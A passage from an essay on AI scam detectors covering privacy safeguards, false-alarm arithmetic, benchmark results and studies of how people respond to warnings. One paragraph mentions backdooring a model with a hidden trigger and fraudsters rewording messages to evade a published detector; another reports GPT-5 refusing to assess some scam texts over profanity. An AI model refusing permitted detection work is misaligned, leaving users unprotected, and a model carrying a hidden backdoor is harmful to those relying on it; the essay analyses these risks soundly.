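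The last safeguard covers statistics. Meta wants to know how often warnings appear and what users do next, but a precise count from a small group could reveal that a particular person had received one. Phones therefore send daily totals to a sealed part of a server, which combines them, discards results from groups that are too small, and adds random noise. The noise provides differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

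Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The published figures would be almost equally likely if the woman had never used Scam Alert. If ε were 0.1 and δ close to zero, her data could make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Meta's overview does not give the actual values, but it says the phone sends nothing if they fall outside limits built into the app. This stops the statistics from accidentally becoming a reporting channel.

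### What the safeguards leave open

None of these safeguards prevents Meta from openly changing the feature's purpose. Meta could take a model that looks for extremist recruitment, list it on the ledger, sign it properly and send it to every user of Scam Alert. Researchers would notice and could protest, and users could switch the feature off. But the ledger only makes the change visible, so people would still need political or legal means to stop it.

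A government could also order Meta to rewrite the app so that it reported what the model found. The ledger would not show this change, because it records models and not the app's own code. Researchers who examine the app might discover the change, but the order itself could be secret. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government reportedly issued a secret order for access to encrypted data.

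A model can be harmful even if its weights are published. Abelson and colleagues describe "backdooring", in which somebody trains a model to react to a hidden trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Publishing the weights also helps fraudsters, who can reword a message until the model doesn't flag it. This added risk is fairly small, because a determined criminal could probably extract the model from a phone anyway.

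Some of the safeguards Meta described were still promises. Scam Alert was in a limited test, and Meta had not yet released the code for its statistics system or a detailed paper on the design. CyberInsider notes that the guarantees depend on whether researchers can verify what Meta has built.

Despite these gaps, the design makes one kind of expansion harder to hide. Meta can publish a scam-detection model because scam messages are legal to share. It could not publish a model trained on child abuse images, for the reasons Abelson and colleagues gave in 2021. If Meta extended WhatsApp's scanner to detect those images, it would have to stop publishing the weights or publish weights that might leak illegal images. Either choice would attract attention. This answers much of the fear of secret expansion, but not the fear that governments will demand scanning openly, as several in Europe already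 do.

### Google's option to analyse messages in the cloud

Google has moved in the opposite direction. When it introduced Scam Detection for texts in 2025, it promised that all message processing would stay on the phone. Pogorelec reports that in October 2026 Google announced "Enhanced protection", an optional setting that analyses chats with unknown senders in the cloud.

The messages go to Private AI Compute, Google's isolated environment that is meant to keep even Google from reading them. The phone uses remote attestation to confirm that it is connected to the approved software before it sends anything.

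WhatsApp's statistics system relies on similar hardware, and Meta admits that its guarantees "are not absolute". If the protection failed, an intruder could find the messages in Google's system but would find only counts of warnings in Meta's. Google's system therefore exposes users to more harm from such a failure, though a larger model may catch scams that a phone-sized one misses.

This partly confirms the prediction of gradual expansion. In about a year and a half, Google went from promising that messages would stay on the phone to offering to process some of them elsewhere. A critic who predicted in 2025 that the promise would not cover later versions would have been right. But Whittaker warned about new targets, such as reproductive care, and about central control. The announced target is still scams, and the result still goes to the user.

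It matters a lot that the setting is opt-in. A user who leaves it off keeps the old arrangement, so Google hasn't broken its promise to her. A stranger who writes to someone with the setting on hasn't agreed to the analysis, but the stranger hadn't agreed to it when it took place on the phone either.

The slippery-slope prediction would be much better supported if Google turned the cloud option on by default or extended it to calls. Both are plausible, since Google launched its on-device check of texts on by default. For now the cloud option only weakly supports the prediction, but it is good evidence that a promise about where processing happens can be short-lived.

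### Chilling effects

A scanner might do harm even if its purpose never changed, because people who think something is listening may say less. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Abelson and colleagues argue that client-side scanning worsens the effect by putting "a spy in the owner's private digital space", on a device that people use for notes, photos and intimate messages.

The best-known evidence comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored communications. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell abruptly after the revelations, and that the longer-term trend changed too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in several countries before and after the revelations, and found that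 people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

In a survey of about 520 American writers later in 2013 by PEN, an association of writers, 24% said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone or email conversations. Writers who worry about surveillance were probably more likely to answer, and people don't always report their own behaviour accurately. The studies of Wikipedia and Google avoid both problems because they measured what people did, but they covered reading and searching rather than conversation.

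All three studies concern a government that monitored people without asking them and could punish them. A woman who has switched on a scam detector is in a very different position, because she chose the monitoring. The search study suggests that fear of consequences causes much of the effect, and a private warning has few consequences for an honest person. The person she is talking to may react more strongly, since they may not know what an unexplained beep during the call means.

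People also respond to what they believe about a scanner, however it is designed. Meta's ledger may reassure a security researcher, but hardly anyone else will look at it. A user who has heard that her phone "listens for scams" may assume that someone at Google hears her too, and avoid mentioning an illness or an affair. Cryptography can't prevent this unless people trust those who check it.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some volunteers a scam detector and others an ordinary phone, then ask both groups a month later which subjects they had avoided on calls. If the fear of being reported matters as much as the search study suggests, the difference between the groups would be small if the detector warned only its owner, and considerably larger if it could also alert a bank or the police.

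## How often detectors are wrong and what a false alarm costs

Even if a scam detector catches almost every scam, most of its alarms can still be false, because genuine calls vastly outnumber scams. Every position on protective AI depends on how often alarms are false. Someone who agrees to warnings needs to know how many false ones to expect, and anyone who wants phones to end suspicious calls needs to know how many honest callers will be cut off.

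### Why most alarms can be false

Take 10,000 calls from unknown numbers and suppose that 50 of them are scams. These figures are illustrative, as are the error rates that follow. The detector catches 95% of the scams, which is 47 or 48 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 genuine calls, it raises 199 false alarms, so only about 19% of its alarms are correct. That share is its precision. If *b* is the base rate (the share of calls that are scams), *s* the share of scams caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then

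precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 calls | Precision | False alarms for someone who gets ten unknown calls a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,990 | 2% | About two a week |
| 2% | 199 | 19% | About ten a year |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% | One every two years |

Catching more scams would barely improve precision. If the detector missed no scams but still flagged 2% of genuine calls, its precision would rise from 19% to 20%. Choosing which calls to monitor helps much more. If 500 of the 10,000 calls were scams, 71% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. Google's detector already skips saved contacts, which should raise the share of scams among the calls it monitors, though Google doesn't say by how much.

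The base rate also explains why a risk score is not the probability that a call is a scam. Researchers often train and test detectors on sets in which half the calls are scams. Suppose that in such a set, 95% of calls with a score of 0.95 are scams, or 19 for every genuine call with that score. On a real phone, where genuine calls are 199 times as common as scams, calls with the same score would include 19 scams for every 199 genuine calls, so the chance that one of them is a scam is about 9%.

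### When an alarm is worth raising

A detector with low precision may still be worth having if its mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that a call is a scam, *L* the loss to expect from a scam if nobody intervenes, *e* the share of that loss that the intervention averts, and *C* the cost of intervening in a genuine call. By the inequality that Camerer and colleagues used for cooling-off periods, intervening does more good than harm on average when

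*peL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *eL*) > *C*, so the phone should act when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*).

The average loss in British fraud cases that begin by phone is about £3,800, but this covers only people who lost money, and most scam calls fail. If one in 50 would succeed, the expected loss per scam call, *L*, is £76. Suppose a warning averts 40% of that loss, and a warning on a genuine call costs £2 in worry and wasted time. Warnings are then worthwhile when the chance that a flagged call is a scam exceeds 2 / (2 + 30.4), or about 6%. The detector with 19% precision meets this threshold, unlike the one with 2% precision.

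Now suppose that ending the call averts 70% of the loss but costs £60 on average when the caller is genuine, because some people miss a deadline or an appointment. Compared with doing nothing, a block is worthwhile above 53%. But the phone could have given a warning instead, so the block has to justify its extra cost by its extra benefit:

*p* > (*C*ᵦ − *C*ᵥ) / ((*C*ᵦ − *C*ᵥ) + (*e*ᵦ − *e*ᵥ)*L*),

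where β marks the block and ᵥ the warning. That gives 58 / (58 + 22.8), or about 72%. Between 6% and 72% the phone should warn, and only above 72% should it hang up.

These thresholds depend heavily on *L*. A designer who carelessly used the full £3,800 would set the blocking threshold at about 5%, and the detector with 19% precision would then hang up on about four genuine callers for every fraudster. The full amount is more appropriate once a victim believes the caller and has the payment screen open, which is a good reason to tie stronger interventions to what the user is doing, as Android does when it pauses a banking app.

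An anti-paternalist can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it justifies a block. The formula treats overruling someone as a harm that enough benefit can outweigh, which Feinberg's account of sovereignty rules out. It also has no term for consent, and its *p* stays the same if the user has read the warning, believes it and wants to continue, so it counts stopping a real scam as pure gain even when she has knowingly chosen the risk. A designer could add a term for the harm of overruling such users but would have to guess its size. The formula is much less objectionable when it sets the threshold for warnings that a user has requested, because it then only estimates which warnings she would want.

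### Police calls that look like scams

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which genuine calls the researchers use. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used difficult ones, in which a police officer summoned somebody to the station. Its scam calls came from 571 Korean cases in which fraudsters posed as prosecutors. The study compared commercial models tested zero-shot (with instructions but no training for the task) with small models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of both kinds of call.

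Their published table can make false alarms look rarer than they were. Each model's accuracy, false positives and false negatives add up to about 1, so the errors must be shares of all the test cases. One model that flagged everything has a false-positive figure of 0.50, so half the cases were genuine. The share of genuine calls that each model flagged is therefore about twice its false-positive figure, and the share of scams it missed is about twice its false-negative figure.

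| Model | Genuine calls flagged | Scams missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, zero-shot | About 66% | About 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | About 58% | About 0% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | About 20% | About 0% |
| EXAONE (2.4 billion parameters), fine-tuned | About 12% | About 2% |
| Midm Mini, fine-tuned | About 6% | About 46% |
| EEVE Korean (10.8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | About 2% | About 2% |

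In one of the genuine calls, a traffic sergeant asks a man to come in on Friday about a drunk-driving report and to bring his ID. Before fine-tuning, the EEVE model flagged the call as an attempt by the officer to steal the man's personal data, but after fine-tuning it did not flag it.

The 2% rate probably would not hold for other kinds of call. The fine-tuned models were trained on police summonses like those in the test, and nobody tested them on calls from hospitals or banks. The two genuine calls that Kim and colleagues print both have a sergeant with the same name, at stations in different cities, which suggests the calls follow a template. The commercial models in the comparison are also old now.

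The best model, EEVE, was too large to run on the phone itself, as phone makers intend. Kim and colleagues consider models of one or two billion parameters suitable for a phone and would run EEVE on a closed server. A user may therefore have to choose between fewer false alarms and keeping her conversation on the device. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which the phone masks names and account numbers, or summarizes the transcript, before a larger model in the cloud sees it. They warn that removing too much can make detection worse.

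### What newer models do with look-alike calls

*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder test, using AI-generated Chinese calls that begin alike and diverge later. In one pair, a caller claiming to be from a bank's card-security team reports a strange overseas payment. The honest caller tells the customer to check with the bank's official line or a branch. The fraudulent one steers her away from the branch, asks for images of her card and threatens to freeze her account.

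Each of the two monthly test sets contains 600 scams and 300 genuine calls, so a program that flagged every call would be right 66.7% of the time. The researchers tried models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max with prompts in two languages, giving them either audio or a transcript. No combination was right more than 66.9% of the time. Of the 27 combinations, 11 flagged practically every call in June and 15 did in July.

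These results call for caution. GLM-5.2 flagged almost no calls in June and all of them in July, and a swing that large may come from how the researchers ran the model. Some calls may also be impossible to judge, since ten human experts who each labelled 100 of the project's items agreed with the reference labels only 79% of the time on average.

A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained three basic text classifiers, which perfectly separated scams from unrelated conversations and from ordinary telecom service calls. Their scores fell from 1 to between 0.65 and 0.68 on the look-alikes. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a near-perfect detector that performed poorly on the calls from banks and police that its customers most need to receive.

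Results for text messages are similar. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested models on real scam texts that people had posted on Reddit and on a collection of ordinary chats. Llama 3.3 flagged only 0.5% of the chats and missed 6.9% of the scams. If one conversation in 200 were a scam, about half of its alarms would still be false, and the ordinary chats were probably easier to recognize as harmless than a genuine message from a bank. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. It also refused to assess almost 4% of them because of content such as profanity, so a scammer might avoid detection by adding such content.

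The worst result came from a version of Mistral trained to detect fraud on synthetic fraud transcripts, which flagged 60.2% of the ordinary chats. Kim and colleagues had trained their models on as many genuine conversations as scams, which may explain why fine-tuning reduced their false alarms. Letting a model consult labelled examples of scams can also help. According to *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages without such examples and 3.5% with them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* notes that working spam filters typically keep both false alarms and missed spam below 1%.

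### ConScamBench-278 and the people who used its detector

Many scams unfold over weeks of chat. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) built a test set, ConScamBench-278, with 128 scam conversations of eight types, such as romance and fake job offers, and 150 genuine ones. Their detector keeps a running summary of the chat so that it can connect an early promise with a much later request for money. It caught 126 of the scams, usually within the first few messages, and wrongly flagged four of the 150 genuine conversations (2.7%).

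Most of the genuine conversations came from general collections of dialogue, so the researchers also wrote 76 that open like scams but turn out to be innocent. The detector flagged five of these, or 6.6%. With so few conversations, the true rate for chats of this kind could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The detector flagged two of the ten wrong-number chats, in which a stranger texts by mistake and keeps talking, and none of the ten bank alerts. The other three false alarms involved a relative who needed money, a discussion of cryptocurrency and a plan to buy gift cards.

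On the main test, 97% of the alarms were correct, but nearly half the conversations were scams. If one conversation in 200 were a scam, only about 16% of the alarms would be correct, or 7% if the genuine conversations all resembled those in the harder set.

Part of the system checks whether phone numbers, links and email addresses belong to the company a sender claims to represent. Without this check, the detector caught just as many scams but flagged 6.7% of genuine conversations instead of 2.7%. Checking a claim against an outside record evidently prevents mistakes that reading the conversation more closely does not. Android's verified financial calls should have a low error rate for the same reason.

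Adnan and colleagues also ran two user studies. In one, 100 people judged 12 conversations without help. They recognised 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the genuine conversations, and answered "not sure" about a fifth of the time. A detector that flagged 6.6% of genuine chats would thus cast doubt on far fewer of them than these people did. But the participants had volunteered to look for scams, and would presumably be less suspicious in daily life.

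In the other study, 45 people used the detector and received 270 scam warnings between them. They chose a safe action, such as stopping to check, after 86.7% of the warnings. On the 33 occasions when they disagreed with a warning, they still chose a safe action two-thirds of the time and continued the conversation about a fifth of the time.

The researchers wanted to know how people react when the detector errs, but they can't learn this from these figures, which divide responses by whether the user agreed with the warning rather than by whether it was correct. The results therefore group users who rightly continued after a false alarm with those who continued despite a correct warning and were in danger. Participants also said they trusted the system more afterwards, and no one's rating fell on any question. Adnan and colleagues reasonably suspect that people were being polite.

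### A detector on Korean phones

Figures from a working service are valuable because laboratory tests cannot reproduce the calls people receive. Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean telecoms company KT launched an AI detector for calls on January 22, 2025, and announced 90.3% accuracy after two months. KT based the figure on 1,528 flagged calls, of which 392 were confirmed as scams through police blacklists or known impersonations of police and prosecutors. The false alarms included ordinary calls about bills and debt collection.

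"Accuracy" here seems to mean precision, since KT counted only flagged calls. On that reading, the figure would imply about 150 false alarms. Commsrisk, a trade publication that praised KT for admitting to any false alarms, notes that the figure covers only flagged calls that could be verified. It therefore leaves out the uncertain ones, where mistakes are most likely, and does not measure missed scams. Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection* gives a figure of 91.6% for the first half of 2025, when KT analysed 14.6 million calls.

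If one call in 200 were a scam and the detector caught 95% of them, a precision of 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. That is far lower than the laboratory tests suggest. KT may have set its threshold high and accepted that it would miss many scams, or the calls it could verify may have been unusually clear cases. To find out, KT would have to check a random sample of all calls, including those its detector did not flag.

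### Accents, dialects and small tests

A detector that works from transcripts also depends on how accurately the software transcribes speech. If it gets accented speech wrong, the transcript may lose the words that show a call is innocent. I infer this risk from indirect evidence, since none of these tests compares error rates for native and second-language speakers.

The indirect evidence is worrying. One simple classifier flagged about 4% of the genuine calls when Liu and colleagues gave it the written dialogues, but 42% in a test on transcripts that speech recognition software had made from the audio. Transcription errors probably explain part of the difference, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. The audio used the voices of 29 men and only six women, and the researchers admit that these speakers don't represent the population.

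Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, describe a detector that analyses the sound of a call, not a transcript. It gives its first score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds. They used 47 synthetic English voices with a range of accents, but they have not validated the detector for regional accents or for different groups of people. They advise against using it to block calls automatically, because of false positives.

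Tests in other languages tend to be small. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) found that several models made no false alarms, but its dataset had only 100 calls. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no mistakes in *n* genuine calls, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if all 100 Turkish calls had been genuine, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that a detector's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine calls without a false alarm.

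### Who pays for a false alarm

The £2 and £60 in the worked example are averages, so they do not show the worst cases. A hospital often rings from a number the patient has not saved, asks for her date of birth and wants a quick answer. If a warning makes her hang up, she will usually lose only the time it takes to ring back, but she might lose an appointment she has waited months for. People who are ill or in debt get more of these calls, so they will also get more false alarms.

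False alarms harm callers just as unevenly. A detector can have a false-positive rate of 2% overall and still flag a large share of the calls that a debt collector or a hospital billing clerk makes, because their work involves asking strangers about money. KT's false alarms followed this pattern. Kim and colleagues add that mistaking real police calls for scams could disrupt investigations. A clerk can at least explain and offer a number to call back, but a mother may block her son when he texts from a new phone to ask for money, and he won't know why if the warning appeared only on her screen.

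False alarms also make later warnings less useful. At 19% precision, a user sees about four false alarms for every correct warning and may reasonably start to ignore them all, which would lower *e* in the formula. If warnings averted 20% of the loss instead of 40%, the threshold for giving one would rise from about 6% to 12%. A designer who lowers the threshold to catch a few more scams may therefore protect the user less.

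### When a flag leaves the phone

All these harms come from alarms that only the phone's owner sees. A false alarm can do far more damage if a company acts on it or passes it to the police, as a father in San Francisco discovered in 2021. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times story by Kashmir Hill, calls him Mark. His son's penis was swollen and sore, and a nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. Mark took them on his Android phone.

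Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse. The company disabled Mark's account, and the police opened an investigation. According to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*, he lost his contacts, emails, photos and Google phone plan. That December the police sent him a letter with copies of their search warrants. An investigator had requested everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history, according to Hill's account as quoted by the blog Max Frequency (2022).

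The San Francisco police cleared Mark, and police in Houston cleared another father in a similar case. EFF, an American digital rights group, says that Google still refused to restore Mark's account after he sent proof that the police had found no crime. EFF also says that Google employees had looked through his whole collection of family photos, and that this human review did not change the company's decision.

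The scanner was meant to protect children, not the phone's owner, so this was not paternalism. The harm it aims to prevent is so grave that it may justify more false alarms than would be acceptable from a scam detector. But the same photographs would have harmed Mark very little if the software had only shown him a private warning. Almost all the damage came from what Google and the police did after the flag left his phone.

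The threshold formula shows how much more likely a scam must be to justify reporting a caller than to justify privately warning the user. Suppose a false report costs an innocent caller £5,000 in legal fees, lost accounts and distress, and a correct one saves later victims £1,000. Reporting the caller as well as warning the user is then worthwhile only if the probability of a scam is above 5,000 / (5,000 + 1,000), or about 83%. The threshold for a private warning in the earlier example was only 6%.

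## Whether warnings and pauses change what people do

In the worked example, a warning averted 40% of the expected loss and ending the call averted 70%, but both figures were guesses. Measuring them would require comparing the losses of two groups facing the same frauds, one with the intervention and one without. Several research teams have compared people who got a warning with people who did not, but they measured suspicion, correct answers or key presses rather than money lost. Their results are fairly good evidence of whether people take in a warning, but much weaker evidence of whether it protects their savings.

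### A fake prosecutor on the line

Kim and colleagues, who tested detectors on Korean calls from fake prosecutors, also tested how warnings affect listeners. In 2024 they recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59 and analysed the answers of 90 of them, in three groups of 30. Everyone heard the same scripted call through headphones. In it, a man posing as an investigator at the Seoul prosecutors' office claims to have found bank accounts in the listener's name at a crime scene, then asks about the listener's real accounts.

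One group got no alert, and another saw a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. The rest saw, throughout the call, predictions of what he would say next, along with a notice that the call was a scam. After each of five stages, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer), with 4 meaning "not sure".

| Stage of the call | No alert | One warning | Predictions | *p* |
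| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caller introduces the case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 | 0.51 |
| Caller says the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 | 0.16 |
| Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 | 0.35 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 | 0.04 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the alerts had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05, which is true only for the last two stages.

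Kim and colleagues conclude that predictions work and that a single warning does not. They base the second claim on average suspicion over the whole call, which was 5.13 with one warning and 4.73 with none, not a significant difference. But those averages include three stages before the warning appeared. After it appeared, people who got it were almost as suspicious as those who had seen predictions throughout. A simple test on the published figures gives about *p* = 0.02 for the final-stage difference between one warning and none. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a well-timed warning raises suspicion, but weak evidence that predictions add much to it. The predictions also came with the police logo and an alert tone, which may have had their own effect.

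The setting limits what the results show about real calls. For ethical reasons, the researchers told participants beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, and even the group with no alert began at 5.07. Nobody heard a genuine call, so a warning that made people distrust every prosecutor would have scored just as well. The researchers also showed only predictions they judged accurate. Their best model scored 0.68 out of 1 at predicting the next line, and the models small enough for a phone scored between 0.33 and 0.53.

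The participants had no money at stake, and the questionnaire had no question about whether they would hang up. A rating of 6 means a listener thinks the caller is probably a fraud, but frightened people sometimes pay callers they distrust.

### Help with suspicious messages

In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) asked 78 people to judge eight chats, four of them scams and four innocent. Thirty-six people had no help. The other 42 saw a score for how likely the chat was to be a scam and a prediction of what a scammer would say next. The prediction should resemble the real reply in a scam but look absurd in an innocent chat.

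Predicting a caller's next request addresses a weakness of ordinary warnings. A woman on the phone with her supposed bank cannot check a "this may be a scam" notice without leaving the call. If her phone predicts that the caller will next ask her to keep the matter secret, and he does, she has some evidence that she can judge for herself.

People with help judged 95.2% of the chats correctly, compared with 89.6% for people without it. They missed 3% of the scams, compared with 12% for people without help, and wrongly suspected 6.5% of the innocent chats, compared with 9%. Nearly all the improvement on scams came from a fake job offer, which 64% of people recognised without help and 95% with it. The two groups differed in age, and the gain on the job scam fell from 31 percentage points to 23 after Tan and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics.

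The help made no significant difference to how many people recognised the romance scam, but 94% recognised it unaided, so there was little room for improvement. The result is poor evidence about real romance scams, in which the scammer may spend a month or two building trust, because the participants read only a short extract and had no emotional attachment to the scammer.

The researchers wrote the predictions and set the scores by hand, knowing the right answers. Anyone who trusted the score would have judged all eight chats correctly, so the experiment mostly measured whether people accept correct advice. Tan and colleagues also built a real model that imitates scammers, and 20 volunteers tried either this model or an untuned one on their own past conversations. The scammer model's replies fit 14 of 16 scams, but they also fit 4 of 14 normal conversations. In those four, a user might have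 taken the match as a sign of fraud.

Written explanations did not help. In a separate test with the same participants, people who saw an AI model's verdict and its reasons were right 93.5% of the time, and people without it were right 95.1% of the time, so most people could again manage without help. Tan and colleagues also report that under-25s found the predictions less useful for job scams, and call it a paradox that the people most at risk value the help least. The standard errors suggest that only one person who got the predictions was under 25, so this finding provides almost no evidence about that age group.

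### Early warnings and late ones

An AI that warns someone at the start of a call has little evidence to go on, but if it waits until the end, the person may already have paid. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* by running five language models on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. They did not test warnings on people and left a user study for later.

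When the models had to answer "fraud" or "safe" after every turn, they caught at least 98% of the scams, but they also raised many false alarms on synthetic calls that contained suspicious words. One model flagged an airline agent who mentioned a payment while rebooking a flight. The researchers then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait. For ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, precision on the synthetic calls rose from 70% to 85%, while the share of scams caught fell from 100% to 94%. In a call from a fake police officer, the alarm moved from the sixth utterance to the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details.

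The Korean experiment suggests that delaying a warning until the caller asks for financial information may reduce its effect only slightly. Predictions in the first three stages produced no significant rise in suspicion, and a single warning at the request did nearly as well by the end as repeated predictions. However, a real victim may be harder to persuade by then, because she has spent twenty minutes cooperating with someone she believes is an investigator.

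### Warnings on people's own phones

In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings on people who, unlike laboratory volunteers, did not know they were being tested. The researchers cold-called 72 Americans, half of them legally blind, the day before an interview that they had presented as being about something else. A recorded voice offered a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, then told the listener to press one. Some recordings began with a short warning, some with a longer one that explained the trick, and some with none.

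Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other believed the warning and wanted to waste the scammer's time. Everyone who heard no warning also avoided pressing 1, so there was no compliance for a warning to reduce, yet the researchers conclude that the warnings work. In the interest-rate version, 20 of the 36 calls went to voicemail.

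Adnan and colleagues' test of their detector with 45 people has the same gap. The users usually chose a safe action after a warning, but the study had no group without warnings, and many of them might have been careful anyway. The cold calls did show what people do on their own phones, which is mostly to ignore strangers. A field study therefore has to be very large to include enough people who would otherwise have paid.

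### Evidence on delays

The case for a pause is based on the idea that people pay because they are rushed. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) supports this idea, as time pressure was the cue most strongly associated with payment. But an association in victims' accounts cannot show that a delay would have stopped the victims from paying, and the paper calls for randomised tests of cooling-off periods.

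Making people stop and think does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots that used manipulative tactics to steer people's decisions. Some participants learned about the tactics beforehand, while others got a warning during the chat. Some in each group also had to complete a reflection exercise. Only the mid-chat warning without the exercise, which people could dismiss at once, made a significant difference to how often they went along with the chatbot. This does not prove that reflection made the warning worse, and manipulation by a chatbot differs from pressure by a fraudster who sets a deadline. Still, designers cannot assume that adding friction will protect people better.

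Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Staff can use that time to call the customer and look into the recipient, whereas nobody investigates anything during Android's thirty-second wait. The effect of one kind of delay therefore can't be inferred from the effect of the other. Banks could also measure the result in money, because they can see whether the customer pays later and whether she reports a fraud.

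### Habituation

Habituation means that a person responds less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Unlike the reasonable distrust that false alarms cause, it can set in even if every warning is correct.

Early studies of web browsers found that people heed some security warnings, contrary to common belief. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which lead to fake websites. When the browser blocked the page and made people choose, 79% heeded the warning. Only one person heeded a warning that did not interrupt. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million real warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, which often appeared on harmless sites. But Chrome and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings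 about malware and phishing.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a working week to see how they responded to repeated warnings. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded app permission warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

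These findings favour rare warnings that interrupt the user. People are more likely to get used to scam alerts they see twice a week than ones they see once a year. Those who swipe away dozens of other notifications a day may also swipe away a scam alert. Shen and colleagues add that frequent false alerts may lead users to switch the protection off.

Browser research also suggests that warnings can do more than inform. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign of Chrome's warning about insecure connections. Most people still did not understand the threat, but many more turned back, largely because the new design made the safe choice prominent and the other hard to find. A scam alert with a large red "End call" button could protect people in the same way, by steering them, and anyone who defends warnings as purely informative should be uneasy about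 that.

### How scammers prepare victims for the warning

A fraudster who expects a warning can explain it away before it appears. The scripts that Kim and colleagues drew from real Korean cases contain much of what he would need. The caller has the victim write down his name and department, and tells her not to discuss the case with anyone until she has proved her innocence. He asks whether she is at home or at work, claiming that other voices would make the recording useless as evidence. Later he warns that she may face arrest if she misstates her bank balance by more than a million won (several hundred pounds).

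Each instruction has an official-sounding reason, and together they cut her off from anyone who might tell her the truth. The supposed recording also gives her an innocent explanation for any beep from a scam detector. Kim and colleagues add that a scammer can counter a "fake prosecutor" alert with forged court documents and more legal threats.

The order to keep quiet comes while the caller is preparing the recorded interview, before he asks about money. In the experiment, suspicion was lowest at that stage in all three groups. The formal procedure seems to have reassured the participants even though they knew the call might be fake.

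A warning could predict the scammer's coaching, for example, "He may tell you to keep this secret, or that this alert is a mistake." If he then says either, he confirms the warning. This is the best argument for predictions, although the experiment did not show that they work better than a single alert. Predictions work only while scammers keep to a script. The Korean calls date from 2015 to 2019, and a criminal who learns what the warnings predict can say something else.

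### When people are open to help

Some scam targets have doubts before any software warns them. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) analysed 405 Reddit posts from people who wanted help with scams. The researchers, who work at Google, found that scammers exploited five main feelings: fear, guilt or the wish to do good, trust, hope, and the need to belong.

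In 75 of the posts, somebody was still deciding whether to engage. The researchers think people at this stage are especially likely to consider a warning, because they have stopped to ask whether the offer is real. In 186 posts, the writer or somebody close to them had already suffered harm and wanted to limit it. These people were often frightened, but they too wanted to know what was going on and what to do.

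Another 32 posts, usually written by worried relatives or friends, were about people in denial. About half of the posts on romance scams were of this kind. An on-screen warning seems unlikely to persuade someone when relatives and friends could not, so a warning about an online lover probably has the best chance of working in the first weeks of the relationship.

People who post on Reddit have already decided to seek another opinion, so the study cannot show how many victims ever do so. It does show that people can suspect a scam and still comply. One job seeker had a "bad feeling" about an offer but could not risk missing a real job. Warning this person that the offer may be a scam would add nothing. A more useful warning would explain how to check the employer, or say that real employers do not charge applicants a fee. Someone threatened by a supposed cartel may need to hear that thousands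 of strangers get the same message. The listeners in Kim and colleagues' study all heard a threat, so the results may not apply to scams that offer love or money.

### Google's claim about its British pilot

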